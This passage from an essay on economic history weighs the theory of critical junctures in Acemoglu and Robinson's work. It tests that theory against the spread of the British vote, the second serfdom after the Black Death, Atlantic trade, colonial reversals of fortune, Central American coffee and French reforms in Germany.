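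British rulers conceded the vote because they feared revolution. In July 1830 a revolution in Paris brought down the French king, and that same year farm laborers rioted across southern England. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from about 8 percent of adult men to only about 16 percent. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he wanted to end hopes of it. By 1884 about 60 percent of men had the vote. Parliament extended it to all men and many women in 1918, and to women on equal terms in 1928.

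Grey badly misjudged where his first step would lead, and he might not have taken it if he had known. The book similarly argues that landowners would have fought the 1832 Reform Act much harder if it had included repeal of the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high for their benefit. Parliament repealed those laws in 1846, after the Act had weakened the landowners' hold on it. Gradual reform got past Result 4 partly because the losers didn't foresee the later steps.

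The authors also credit the virtuous circle, which in their view had made repression less attractive and less practical. Their own comparison suggests that practicality mattered more, because the same British ruling class used force freely in India and the Caribbean, where the people demanding rights had far less power to resist it.

The Soviet Union left its path through a larger miscalculation. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became its leader in 1985, wanted to revive the socialist system. He relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections in 1989, and in 1990 got the Communist Party to give up its constitutional monopoly on power. Politicians in the Soviet republics used their new freedom and election victories to demand sovereignty. A coup by hard-liners failed in August 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved. A society that leaves one extractive arrangement can end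 up in another. In Russia, privatization put much of the state's wealth into a few hands, and later presidents concentrated political power again.

### Change without a juncture

These exits all involve a crisis, and some political scientists think crises are given too much weight. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen reject the picture of long stability interrupted by short ruptures. They argue that small changes can add up to a transformation without any dramatic event, and that an institution can also survive a dramatic event largely unchanged. The South's labor system after 1865 fits this second pattern fairly well.

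James Mahoney and Thelen set out the main forms of gradual change in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In layering, reformers keep an old rule and add new ones beside it. A government that is afraid to cut public pensions can subsidize private ones, and after some decades the private ones may matter more. In conversion, people turn an existing institution to a new purpose. Germany passed a law in 1897 that strengthened independent craftsmen as a counterweight to the socialist labor movement. The apprenticeship system that grew from it later became central to German industry, and unions helped to run it. Mahoney and Thelen also include policy drift, as with the unadjusted minimum wage.

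Mahoney and Thelen argue that the form of change depends on how easily defenders of the status quo can veto it and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. Reformers who face strong vetoes tend to turn to layering or policy drift. Conversion is more likely when vetoes are weak and the rules leave a lot of discretion.

This adds to Result 1. People in power may like the rules, but the rules are never completely clear, and those who lost the argument over them keep looking for another reading. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870. Nobody repealed it, but Southern states adopted tests and taxes that did not mention race, the federal government let them, and for most of a century the amendment did little for Black voters in Alabama. Federal officials began to enforce it seriously in 1965, with no change to its text.

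The history of Britain's franchise also supports the gradualists. Over 96 years, a series of acts, each amending the last, turned Parliament from an assembly of landowners into a democratic legislature. *Why Nations Fail* itself calls this a "gradual virtuous circle". Anyone who attributes the change to a critical juncture has to go back to 1688, and that juncture explains why reform was possible, but not much about when it came or how far it went.

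The gradualists' categories are much more useful for describing change than for predicting it. A new private pension scheme would count as layering in its first year whether it eventually displaced the public one or remained a minor supplement.

### Junctures that settle nothing

In *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015), Michael Bernhard argues that a critical juncture can lead to prolonged instability, in which no arrangement lasts long enough to reproduce itself. France after 1789 went through the Terror, Napoleon's empire and two returns to monarchy before the Third Republic began in 1870. Bolivia had eleven constitutions in the nineteenth century, Peru nine and Colombia eight.

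Acemoglu and Robinson argue that in the Latin American cases the distribution of power persisted even as constitutions changed, with landed elites keeping their power and rural workers remaining poor and coerced. Under several sets of rules, Colombia's two traditional parties shared offices between them and used fraud and violence to keep rivals out. This explanation fits France less well, because the revolution destroyed the old aristocracy's legal privileges and the country still took eighty years to settle on a form of government.

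Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model allows both patterns. In its simplest version, the economic outcome is equally likely under democracy and dictatorship. When they limit how much de facto power an elite can use in a democracy, society instead switches back and forth between regimes, with odds that depend on the current regime. The influence of the starting point fades, as in the earlier example of countries moving between dictatorship and democracy.

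Acemoglu and colleagues can accept much of the gradualists' argument, since they also think that most institutions keep changing in directions that depend on the past. Even the extrinsic change in Result 6 does not require a long period of unchanging rules before the shock.

That reply preserves the theory but removes most of its contrast between stability and rupture, at least for particular laws and constitutions. The remaining claim is that power, meaning control of land, weapons and organization, shifts more slowly than the rules do. This version risks explaining everything, because unchanged rules and changed rules that leave people poor would both count as evidence that the elite has persisted. The claim becomes testable only when researchers measure power separately from the outcomes it is meant to explain, as the studies of Alabama landholdings and Texas legislators do.

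Those studies also cast doubt on whether bigger shocks have bigger effects. The Civil War was the most violent rupture in American history, but within about fifteen years the planters had recovered much of their control. Migration, the mechanical cotton picker and a protest movement did more lasting damage to their system, over roughly three decades. The war ended slavery for nearly four million people but left the land in the same hands. The size of a shock is therefore a poor guide to whether it will send a society down a new path. A better guide is whether it changed what each group could do to the others once the fighting stopped.

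## Did the Black Death divide eastern from western Europe in this way?

The Black Death is the standard example of a critical juncture in *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed about 30 percent of Europeans between 1347 and 1351. Most survivors farmed land that belonged to a lord, and many were serfs, who owed the lord unpaid work and could not leave without permission. With so many dead, lords had to compete for workers. English landlords resisted with wage controls and heavy fees for permission to leave, but by 1400 they had failed, and by about 1500 serfdom was nearly gone from western Europe. East of the river Elbe, lords eventually took over peasant land, restricted movement and typically demanded two or three days of unpaid work a week. Historians call this the second serfdom, and it lasted into the nineteenth century.

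In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, eastern and western Europe had nearly the same institutions in 1346. Eastern lords were slightly better organized and held somewhat more consolidated estates, while western towns and peasants were a little stronger. The epidemic made these differences decisive. The Black Death looks like a better test of the theory than the division of Korea, because the differences existed before the shock.

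### Scarce labor and the balance of power

For much of the twentieth century, historians explained the end of serfdom by supply and demand. M. M. Postan argued that after the plague peasants were scarce enough to bargain their way to freedom. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued, by contrast, that landowners have the most to gain from forcing peasants to work when labor is scarce, because free workers are then expensive. Postan's argument fits western Europe and Domar's fits the east, but neither explains both.

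Robert Brenner made this divergence the center of his attack on demographic explanations in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976). When labor was scarce, peasants had good reason to demand freedom and lords had equally good reason to bind them to the land, so we cannot tell from supply and demand which side would win. In Catalonia the lords passed laws against peasant movement and for decades seemed to be succeeding. Then the peasants raised armies, and in 1486 they won their personal freedom and secure rights to their land. Scarcity was not necessary for emancipation either, since peasants around Paris, in the most crowded region of France, had gained their freedom by the end of the thirteenth century.

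Brenner traced the difference between east and west to how villages were organized. In western Germany, peasants shared pastures and had to agree on when to plow and harvest, so they were used to acting together. Over generations they forced lords to accept elected village heads and written charters. Many western villages also had two or more lords, whom the peasants could play off against each other. Eastern villages were mostly newer. Lords had organized their settlement, usually with one lord to a village and no common land, and the village head remained the lord's representative or passed the post to his heirs.

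Samland, in East Prussia, is an eastern exception that supports the argument. It had kept its older village communities, and in 1525 it became the center of the only large peasant revolt in the northeast. The revolt failed, as most large peasant revolts did, and Brenner gives more weight to slow resistance, village by village. That kind of strength is hard to measure before the plague, so there is a risk of inferring it afterward from who won. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), later scholars stressed class struggle, state power and the wider institutional framework, but explained each society differently.

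### When scarcity leads to coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put Postan's and Domar's arguments into one model. An employer first chooses an amount of coercion, g, which can include armed guards, friendly courts or the confiscation of workers' papers. A worker who refuses the job gets ū − g, where ū is what she could get elsewhere. If she accepts, her effort determines the chance, a, that the work succeeds. A success produces x units of output that sell at price P, and the employer then pays her a wage w. The employer's expected profit is

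a(Px − w) − the cost of coercion

When the employer uses both wages and punishments, the wage needed to keep the worker rises one for one with ū and falls one for one with g. An extra unit of coercion therefore saves the employer a units on average, where a is the worker's effort, so coercion is worth more when effort is higher. Employers want more effort when Px − ū is larger. Coercion therefore rises with the value of output and falls when workers have better alternatives.

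Scarce labor can raise the price of grain, because less reaches the market, but it may also make workers worth more to employers in towns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before an epidemic a successful harvest sells for 20 and a worker could earn 8 elsewhere, a gap of 12. Afterward the harvest sells for 26. The worker's alternative rises to 16 near thriving towns, so the gap shrinks to 10 and coercion falls. It rises only to 10 where towns are weak, so the gap grows to 16 and coercion increases.

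Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in eastern Europe the loss of population raised farm prices more than it improved workers' alternatives. Prices after the plague do not fit this well. Urban goods became more expensive relative to farm goods, and the historian William Hagen found that grain farming in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin, had become unprofitable between 1375 and 1450. Grain prices recovered in the 1500s, when the population was growing again. The model can explain why lords wanted more forced labor then, but labor was becoming less scarce.

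Newer estimates from within serf societies support Domar. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) studied plagues in the Baltics and found that labor scarcity substantially increased coercion, especially where peasants had few alternatives and landlords faced little competition for workers. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie compared more than 11,000 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found more coercion where labor was scarcer. Neither study explains why western peasants had better alternatives.

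### Cities on both sides of the Elbe

*Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence* (Bosshart and Dittmar, 2021) is the most detailed test of the juncture itself. Bosshart and Dittmar collected data on 2,250 German-speaking cities from the *Deutsches Städtebuch*, a historical encyclopedia of German towns. Records of wages and population are too patchy before 1350, so they used construction instead. For every half century from 1200 to 1699, they recorded whether each city began a major building project, such as a church, a town hall or a merchant's palace. They counted the 760 cities east of the Elbe and its tributary the Saale as eastern, and the other 1,490 as western.

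Before the plague, construction was increasing similarly in both regions. After 1350 it kept growing in the west but stagnated in the east. Bosshart and Dittmar compared the change within eastern cities with the change within western ones, so that lasting differences between cities cancel out. In an average half century, 27 percent of all cities began a major project. After 1350, the eastern share fell 8 percentage points behind the western trend, a little under a third of that average. The one-third drop the paper reports is therefore relative to what the east would have built had its construction kept pace with the west's.

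The evidence on manufacturing is weaker. In the simplest comparison, the eastern shortfall is about 1 point, on an average of 4, and is not statistically significant. It grows to 3.4 points once the estimate allows for different trends in the two regions, since eastern manufacturing may have been growing faster before the plague. Textiles hardly diverged, and the west's advantage was mostly in clothing and a mixed group of newer industries.

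Eastern and western Germany differ in many ways, so the most useful comparison is between cities close to the river. The 343 eastern and 342 western cities within 100 kilometers of it had similar soils, access to river transport and density of towns. The eastern shortfall in construction was larger among these cities, at about 19 points, although the margin of error runs from roughly 6 to 33. Part of the shortfall may come from western towns drawing business across the river, because each project that moved would count twice, as a western gain and an eastern loss.

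Bosshart and Dittmar also repeated the calculation with hypothetical borders up to 200 kilometers to either side of the real one. The estimated decline was largest at the real border and shrank as they moved the line away from it. A gradual drop from west to east would not produce a peak at the river. This is good evidence that something changed there, but it can't show which of the differences between the two banks mattered.

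Politics diverged too. Cities near the river had been gaining councils, mayors and charters at a similar pace on both sides. After the plague, eastern cities fell behind western ones by 0.36 on a scale that gives one point each for a council, a mayor and a charter, where the average was 1.2. Western cities also won more control over their courts and formed more alliances. In the 1320s the Brandenburg town of Prenzlau had obtained a legal guarantee that nobody would build a castle nearby. A century later, Brandenburg's ruler was subduing his cities by force. Berlin and its twin town Cölln had to give up their shared town hall, their courts and a site for his castle.

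Self-governing cities in the west were far from democratic. Their right to choose their own councils mainly meant that sitting members could pick new ones, which kept power with a few rich families. These institutions were inclusive only in comparison with rule by a lord.

Saxony and Thuringia lie east of the border, but their cities hardly fell behind in construction, while cities elsewhere in the east fell behind by 13 points. Both regions had mines, and Saxony's rulers made political concessions to their cities in return for revenue. Bosshart and Dittmar see this as support for their political explanation, but the support is only partial, because silver and copper could have sustained construction whoever governed the towns.

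### Why serfdom came so late

The second serfdom began long after the plague. Bosshart and Dittmar used tax records from 342 Brandenburg villages, taken in 1375, 1450, 1480, 1570 and 1624, and found that the amount of land nobles farmed for themselves barely changed until the 1500s. Most laws restricting peasant movement also date from the 1500s. Silesia passed its first in 1505, Mecklenburg in 1516, Brandenburg in 1536 and Pomerania only in 1616. For most of the fifteenth century, Brandenburg peasants could still leave a village if they disliked conditions there.

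After that, the change was drastic. Ogilvie, writing on German serfdom, puts the lords' own farms at under 5 percent of the land in western and southern Germany in the early modern period, and at over 50 percent in much of the east. As an example of how lords enforced their demands, she describes a lord's men capturing eight serfs in a Brandenburg village in the late sixteenth century and dragging them behind horses.

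A delay of about 150 years is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a shock quickly puts societies on different paths. Bosshart and Dittmar explain the delay by what happened to cities. The plague shifted income from landowners to townspeople and workers, and rulers short of money tried to take some of it back. In the east, rulers subdued the cities and so became more dependent on the landed nobility. When grain prices rose in the 1500s, the nobles were strong enough to obtain laws that kept their workers from leaving. Within Brandenburg, noble farming later spread most where towns had declined most between 1350 and 1500. Large peasant revolts, by contrast, were rare in Germany before 1500, and none took place along the Elbe border.

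Brenner had already argued against giving towns this role. They held more than a tenth of the population in only a few parts of Europe. Guilds limited who could work there, and leading citizens often owned land and shared the interests of other landlords. The large towns of Brandenburg, Pomerania and Prussia did not object when nobles asked them to legislate against runaway serfs. The Catalan peasants won against their lords without urban allies.

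A town doesn't need to take in many peasants to help those who stay behind, because a lord who fears losing workers may offer all of them better terms. But it has to take in some, and towns that legislated against runaways were not much of a refuge. The dates show that the towns declined first, which counts against explanations that start with serfdom but doesn't show that weak towns caused it. A prince strong enough to storm Berlin might have helped his nobles bind their peasants even if Berlin had never mattered to those peasants.

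The two-stage story also weakens the case for one decisive juncture. In the east outside Saxony and Thuringia, the shortfall in construction is about 6 points if the comparison stops in 1499 and 13 if it runs to 1699. A good part of the measured gap may therefore have opened after the grain boom began. If grain prices had stayed low, eastern Germany might have had weak cities and a largely free peasantry.

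### Was it the same shock?

The theory requires societies with different institutions to suffer a common shock. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler 2021) instead assumes that the plague devastated western Germany and largely spared the east, and argues that the size of the shock decided the outcome. After moderate losses, landlords could still afford to police their workers and could agree not to hire one another's. After very heavy losses, they gained so much by poaching workers that such agreements collapsed.

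They gave each place an exposure score by adding up the death rates in recorded outbreaks, giving more weight to nearby ones. The score covers the surrounding region because workers could move from a spared town to a devastated one. In the 1871 elections to the German parliament, the Conservative Party, which defended the privileges of landed nobles, had a vote share 11 to 14 percentage points lower in districts one standard deviation more exposed. The party's average share was 16 percent. Land was also more equally distributed in more exposed districts. In July 1932, the same difference in exposure was associated with a Nazi vote share 3 to 9 points lower.

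Many other causes could have acted over a gap of more than 500 years, so Gingerich and Vogler looked at steps in between. Among 325 towns, those in harder-hit areas were more likely to introduce local elections between 1300 and 1500. This result was less certain with controls, which were available for only 86 towns. In Prussia in 1816, harder-hit areas had fewer large estates.

Religion is another difficulty. When Gingerich and Vogler control for a district's share of Catholics, its population and whether it was Prussian, the estimate for the Conservative vote falls to between 7 and 9 points and the link with disputed elections disappears. They warn against relying on this check, since the plague may have influenced where the Reformation succeeded. The main estimates for 1932 don't control for religion, though Catholic areas were much less likely to vote Nazi. Plague exposure also follows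 broadly the same geographic pattern as many other things, which is a general problem for persistence studies.

This design tests whether bigger shocks produced more change. It does not test whether a small earlier difference determined how places responded, because it assumes their institutions were similar or tries to hold them constant. If the result is right, it counts against the theory's use of the Black Death, since east and west would have diverged because the plague was more severe in one than in the other.

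The two pairs of researchers disagree about the basic facts. Bosshart and Dittmar found no difference in death rates between the regions. Recorded outbreaks were somewhat rarer in the east, but near the Elbe the difference was not statistically significant. Bosshart and Dittmar also found that cities with a recorded outbreak did worse afterward, economically and politically, while Gingerich and Vogler found more self-government in harder-hit regions. Both findings could be true if an outbreak hurt the town where it occurred but strengthened workers across the wider region.

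The records are too thin to settle the matter. Only about a tenth of the cities have a recorded outbreak for 1348 to 1351, and the others may have had outbreaks that nobody recorded or whose records have not survived. Cities that escaped at first often suffered later. Nuremberg, for example, has no recorded outbreak in the first wave but has one about ten years afterward. Bosshart and Dittmar therefore treat the shock as the whole loss of population after 1348, including a second wave that killed another 10 to 20 percent in the early 1360s. Gingerich and Vogler count only the first wave, because the later ones were smaller or more local and people had begun to adapt to them. Including the later waves seems more sensible to me because the change took more than a century, but this approach assumes that those waves evened out the losses.

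### How small was the earlier difference?

Before the plague, peasants had stronger legal rights in the east than in the west, because eastern lords had needed settlers and offered them good terms. Brenner himself called the eastern peasantry one of Europe's freest until then. Gingerich and Vogler describe what followed as a reversal of fortune. The claim that the plague widened an existing gap can therefore only be about power or organization, since the gap in peasants' freedom changed direction.

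Bosshart and Dittmar measure the political difference between east and west by the number of competing rulers. More than 400 princes, counts and other lords had claims over German cities in 1348, and a city could more easily win concessions where its neighbors had a different ruler from its own. The paper's figures imply that two cities chosen at random within 100 kilometers of a given city had the same ruler about 8 percent of the time in the west and 28 percent in the east. Near the Elbe, the figures were about 8 percent in the west and 17 percent in the east. Roughly 11 percent of western cities had a constitution or similar document setting out their rights, compared with roughly 6 percent of eastern cities.

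A twofold or threefold difference in the concentration of power is hard to call small. The difference did have little visible effect on the economy before 1348, which is the more interesting half of the theory's claim, but this is less certain near the river. The estimated difference in construction there before the plague is 1 point, with a margin of error that runs from about 10 points in the west's favor to 12 in the east's.

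Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin define path-dependent change as extrinsic when the two societies' institutions would have converged without the shock. City councils and charters were spreading at a similar pace on both sides of the Elbe, but the gap in political fragmentation between east and west stayed roughly constant from 1200 to 1350. The case fits the definition only if we count the institutions of cities and ignore those of the surrounding territories.

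The two sides of the Elbe also differed in ways other than fragmentation. In later slides, Bosshart and Dittmar use a city's side of the river to estimate the effect of fragmentation, and find that it raised construction after the plague by 22 points. This estimate is valid only if the river mattered through fragmentation alone, and they urge care with that assumption. The planned villages and missing commons that Brenner emphasized also lie on one side of the river, so comparing the two sides cannot separate his explanation from theirs.

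All of these differences came from conquest and settlement, and institutional drift, which nobody directs, had little to do with them. Between about 900 and 1200, German princes expanded across the Elbe, hired agents to lay out towns and villages, and gave the new towns charters copied from a few models. The princes designed eastern Germany to be easy to govern, and it was still easy to govern when their successors ruled it after the plague.

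## Did trade, colonisation and revolution have the same effect?

The sea routes that Europeans opened in the 1490s, to the Americas and around Africa to Asia, provide another case, with better records than the plague. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, argue that Atlantic trade, which they define to include colonialism and slavery, led to lasting growth only in countries where other groups could already check the monarch. Where the crown controlled overseas trade, it and its allies took most of the profits. Where it did not, much of the money went to independent merchants, who used it to limit the crown's power further.

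### Atlantic trade and the power of kings

Portugal's crown sold all its Asian spices through one office in Lisbon, and Spain ran its colonial trade through a House of Trade in Seville. In England, Parliament blocked many royal attempts to create monopolies, and individuals and small partnerships did most of the trading. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the earlier difference in limits on rulers with a score from 1 to 7, averaged over 1400 and 1500. A score of 1 means that nothing regularly limited the ruler, while the Netherlands' score of 3 means that the limits were real but weak.

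Income estimates before 1820 are educated guesses, so the main outcome is the share of people living in towns. The data cover 24 European countries at eight dates between 1300 and 1850. In the five countries most involved in Atlantic trade (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain), the urban share rose from 10.1 percent in 1500 to 24.5 percent in 1850. In the rest of western Europe it rose from 11.4 percent to 17 percent. The five had not been urbanising faster before 1500. By 1850 their urban share had risen about 8.5 percentage points more than that of other European countries. Excluding Britain, the difference was about half that.

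The effect of trade also depended on the starting score. According to the main estimate, by 1800 Atlantic trade had changed a trading country's urban share by this many percentage points:

3.74 × [−0.95 + 2.1 × (score − 1)]

The figure 3.74 is the increase in the logarithm of trade volume since 1500. A country that started with a score of 1 lost about 4 points, while one that started with a score of 3 gained about 12.

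This result is less solid than it looks. It rests on only five trading countries, so it is close to comparing Britain and the Netherlands with France, Spain and Portugal. The authors also assigned the pre-1800 scores themselves, mainly from a historical encyclopedia, knowing how each country had turned out. They acknowledge that recent historians think earlier scholars exaggerated the absolutism of Spain's kings. Because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship, it cannot detect a tipping point.

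The estimates allow a rough test of whether the countries would have diverged without the shock. Acemoglu and colleagues let countries with different starting scores follow different trends even if they took no part in Atlantic trade. These trends are not statistically significant for urbanization, as the theory predicts. They are significant in the main estimates for income per head and for later limits on rulers, so part of the divergence may have been unrelated to Atlantic trade.

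Evidence from within countries is more persuasive. In Spain and Portugal, nearly all the extra growth was in Atlantic ports, and their other cities grew more slowly than inland cities elsewhere in western Europe. In Britain, cities that were not Atlantic ports also grew steadily. This is what we would expect if trade had improved institutions for the whole country in Britain but not in Iberia. Venice and Genoa had fairly constrained rulers but no easy access to the Atlantic, and they did not grow rapidly.

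Trade with the rest of the world came to less than 4 percent of western Europe's output before 1800, too little to explain its growth directly. But the profits were large by the standards of politics at the time. English profits from the Atlantic averaged perhaps £200,000 a year between 1601 and 1650, when the government's revenue was between £500,000 and £850,000. In 1640 Charles I had to recall Parliament because he needed about £300,000 to fight the Scots. The Earl of Warwick, who made at least £50,000 in a single year from privateering (licensed attacks on enemy ships), later used his fortune against Charles in the Civil War.

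### What changed in 1688?

Parliament's forces defeated Charles in the 1640s. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's leaders deposed James II with the help of an invading Dutch army. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the settlement that followed made property and loans to the government much safer. Gregory Clark replied in 1996 that rents and returns on land show no break around 1688, and that property had been secure in England long before. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades.

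Steven Pincus and James Robinson have since shifted the argument from legal guarantees to political power. They argue that the revolution mattered because Parliament began to govern and the Whig party used Parliament to promote trade and manufacturing. Clark's evidence is a much bigger problem for the claim about secure property than for this argument.

The argument of *The Rise of Europe* requires only that English institutions improved greatly between the middle of the seventeenth century and the early eighteenth, so it doesn't have to choose between the Civil War and 1688. That is a safer claim, but it makes the juncture last more than half a century and include two revolutions and a foreign invasion.

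It is also uncertain whether Atlantic merchants decided the outcome. Most merchants supported Parliament in the Civil War, but so did many who held royal monopolies and had reason to support the king. Some historians consider religion more important. In the Dutch case, the revolt against Spanish rule began in 1572, but merchants sought direct access to Asian and American trade only in the 1590s. Profits from this trade could have helped the Dutch win the war but did not cause the revolt.

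### Industrialization in the former colonies

The earlier differences within Europe mostly arose at home, but in the colonies Europeans created many of the differences or took over harsh systems that already existed. In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) argue that how Europeans ruled a colony depended largely on how many people already lived there. Europeans could tax a dense population or force it to work, while sparsely populated regions attracted settlers who demanded rights for themselves. In 1536 a Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires but could not enslave enough of the area's scattered inhabitants to feed itself. Starving, the Spaniards retreated upriver to more densely settled Paraguay and enslaved people there.

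Acemoglu and colleagues' main finding is that the former colonies that were richest in 1500 are now among the poorest. Across 41 former colonies, an urban share 10 percentage points lower in 1500 is associated with roughly twice the income per head in 1995. Guatemala's territory was about 9 percent urban in 1500, and Uruguay's had no towns. They calculate that Guatemala was then about 42 percent richer than Uruguay. Their estimate predicts that Uruguay is now about 105 percent richer than Guatemala, which is close to the real gap. When the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are excluded, the relationship is a little over half as strong and only marginally significant. Among countries that Europeans never colonized, those that were more urban in 1500 are richer today.

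The reversal came long after conquest. In 1750 India still produced more industrial goods per head than the future United States, which pulled ahead in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the delay to the kind of investment industry needed. A sugar planter with secure property could invest in land and force others to work it. Early factories depended on investors and inventors from outside the elite, who had little reason to invest if the elite could take the proceeds. The elite might also block new industries that would make its rivals rich.

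To test this, the paper compares countries by their limits on rulers, again scored from 1 to 7, and uses British industrial output as a measure of the opportunity to industrialize. British output rose by 99 points between 1800 and 1913, on a scale where output in 1900 equals 100. The United States scored about 6 points higher than India on average, and the estimated effect is 0.132, so the predicted American gain over India is

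0.132 × 6 × 99 ≈ 78

The actual gain in industrial output per head was about 121, so the prediction accounts for a little under two thirds of it. But the industrial data cover only eight countries, and every colony's score of 1 is assumed. Leaving out the colonies reduces the sample to 32 observations but keeps the estimate about the same.

This case supports the claim that an institutional difference can matter little for prosperity until a new technology arrives. But it is not evidence that the difference can be small, because a Caribbean plantation colony, where most people were slaves, was very unlike a New England colony of small farmers, whatever their incomes.

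### Places, peoples and land

The most direct rival explanation concerns land. Capital as Power's *The 'Reversal of Fortune'* (2021) describes an argument that nineteenth-century globalization favored countries with plenty of unused land. As export prices improved, Australia could bring new land into production and Egypt could not. This would also explain why countries that were crowded in 1500 are poorer today, and roughly when they fell behind. The argument is harder to dismiss for Australia or Argentina than for the United States, where farm output per head grew by only about 30 percent between 1840 and 1900 while manufacturing output per head more than quadrupled.

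Austin (2008), in *The 'reversal of fortune' thesis and the compression of history*, objects that the thesis compresses several periods and kinds of colony into one story. He argues that low labor productivity in parts of Africa preceded the slave trades and was a condition for them, though the trades then made African economies much poorer. Colonial governments also behaved differently depending on whether there were many settlers. Where there were few, governments had an interest in supporting African farmers and traders as well as taxing them. Austin does not deny that colonial institutions mattered, but he argues that the same institution could help growth in one setting and hold it back in another, which a single score cannot show.

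In *Persistence of Fortune*, Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014) test whether fortunes reversed for peoples as well as for places. They trace where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500 and use the level of development in those places. To take invented numbers, if 80 percent of a country's people have ancestors from places that were 10 percent urban in 1500, and the rest have ancestors from places with no towns, the country scores 8, however few towns its own territory had. On this measure there is no reversal, and peoples who were more developed in 1500 have richer descendants today.

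*Persistence of fortune* (Chanda, Cook and Putterman, 2013) still finds a reversal for places with the original measures of early development, but not with three others: the time since people took up farming, the length of their experience with organized states, and the technology they used in 1500. The result for peoples also holds without the four rich settler countries and city states.

This weakens the reversal as evidence for institutions alone, because settlers brought skills and knowledge as well as laws, but it does not show that institutions were unimportant. Acemoglu and colleagues always meant the reversal to describe places, and they note that much of the native population of North America and Australasia did not survive colonization. They also report that current incomes are unrelated to the racial composition of the population once they allow for institutions and early prosperity.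 But people and institutions often arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate using national averages.

The pattern also looks different within countries. LSE Business Review's *The population centres that Columbus found in 1492 persist as major cities* (2017) reports that many of the Americas' old population centers are still major cities. Mexico City, for example, stands on the site of the Aztec capital. So a country can fall behind its neighbors while the same places within it remain the richest.

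### Coffee in Costa Rica and Guatemala

When Central America became independent in 1821, Guatemala had a large Maya population and a powerful merchant guild in its capital. Costa Rica had fewer than 100,000 people, few of them Indigenous, and four main towns whose leading families fought each other for control. European demand for coffee then gave both countries a valuable export.

In the 1830s, Costa Rican governments began giving land to people who planted coffee. Many small farms grew it, although a few wealthy families processed the beans, lent money to growers and controlled exports. In Guatemala, coffee replaced dye as the leading export around 1870. Justo Rufino Barrios, whose Liberal movement took power in 1871, sold communal land to planters and required Maya villages to supply them with workers. His government built up the army and rural militias to enforce these policies.

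The usual explanation is that Guatemala's elite was united enough to seize land and had many villagers to force into work, while Costa Rica's divided elites had to compete for support in a country with spare land. The historian Lowell Gudmundson has questioned part of this, finding that before coffee most Costa Ricans lived in villages and used common land, and that independent family farms spread with the coffee boom. If he is right, small farms were partly a result of the boom and cannot be what determined how Costa Rica responded to it.

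James Mahoney, in *The Legacies of Liberalism* (2001), puts more weight on the choices of Liberal presidents. He compares five Central American countries. In Guatemala and El Salvador, rulers chose rapid reform and relied on a strong army to impose it, and military regimes followed in the twentieth century. Costa Rica's leaders began earlier, moved more gradually and needed less force, and the country later became a stable democracy. In Honduras and Nicaragua, foreign intervention helped cut reform short, and personal dictatorships followed. Mahoney accepts that colonial conditions limited what presidents could do, but he does not think land and labor determined their choices.

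His account convincingly explains how Guatemala's army became so important. It is less clear that Barrios could have chosen Costa Rica's policy, since his supporters wanted workers and most of the available workers lived in Maya villages with land of their own. Five countries are too few to separate a president's choice from his circumstances with much confidence. The shock also differed slightly, because Costa Rica took up coffee about a generation earlier, before it had a planter class able to demand forced labor.

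### French rule in Germany

French armies entered the German Rhineland in 1792, and France later annexed the part west of the Rhine. Napoleon created dependent states farther east, including the Kingdom of Westphalia. In these areas French officials and their allies abolished noble privileges and feudal obligations, weakened or closed the guilds, and introduced a legal code that treated men as equals. Similar changes elsewhere in Germany came later or went less far.

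*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), by Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, compares urbanization in German territories that the French had ruled for different lengths of time. The occupied territories had not been growing faster than the others beforehand. In *Embracing Historical Contingency In Historical Political Economy*, Cantoni and Yuchtman describe the findings as showing no visible effect of occupation in the early nineteenth century but a substantial one late in the century. They attribute the delay to the later arrival of industrial technology, which made it much more rewarding to start a business free of guilds and feudal dues.

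As in Korea, outside powers imposed the institutions, so the case cannot be used to test the claim about drift. The common shock here is industrialization, not the invasion. The case is still evidence against the belief that institutions work only if a society develops them itself, because the 2011 paper found no evidence that French reforms did lasting economic harm.

Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley rejected this account in *The French Revolution and German Industrialization* (2016). They argue that German institutions had been changing long before the French came, and that German governments carried out important reforms themselves. After Napoleon defeated it, Prussia ended serfdom by an edict of 1807 and soon opened most trades to newcomers, so the French shock reached the comparison group too. Comparing occupied and unoccupied territories would therefore understate the effect of the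 French Revolution on Germany as a whole, and would also be a poor measure of what occupation did.

Coal is a more difficult problem. The Ruhr, which became Germany's greatest center of heavy industry, was in an area under French control. Its deep coal had limited value in 1810 but became enormously valuable after 1850, once there were railways and modern ironworks. We would therefore expect coal, like better institutions, to have no effect early on and a large one later. Saxony was also one of the first German regions to industrialize, although France never annexed it.

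### Can a result from one moment apply to another?

Cantoni and Yuchtman (2025), in *Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson*, see a common pattern in colonialism, Atlantic trade and the French Revolution. They call it a historically contingent causal effect, meaning that the size of an institution's effect depends on later events. In their words, "history has a long shadow, but that shadow shifts over time". For example, if a reform had no effect on income in 1830 but raised it by 20 percent in 1900, the average effect of 10 percent would be wrong for both dates.

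Timing helps to rule out some rival explanations. A mild climate or an old cultural habit should have helped a region before 1800 as well as after it, unless something changed its value. Timing is much less useful against rival causes that took effect at the same time as the proposed one. Coal in Germany and empty land in Australia became more valuable just when better institutions are supposed to have begun to help.

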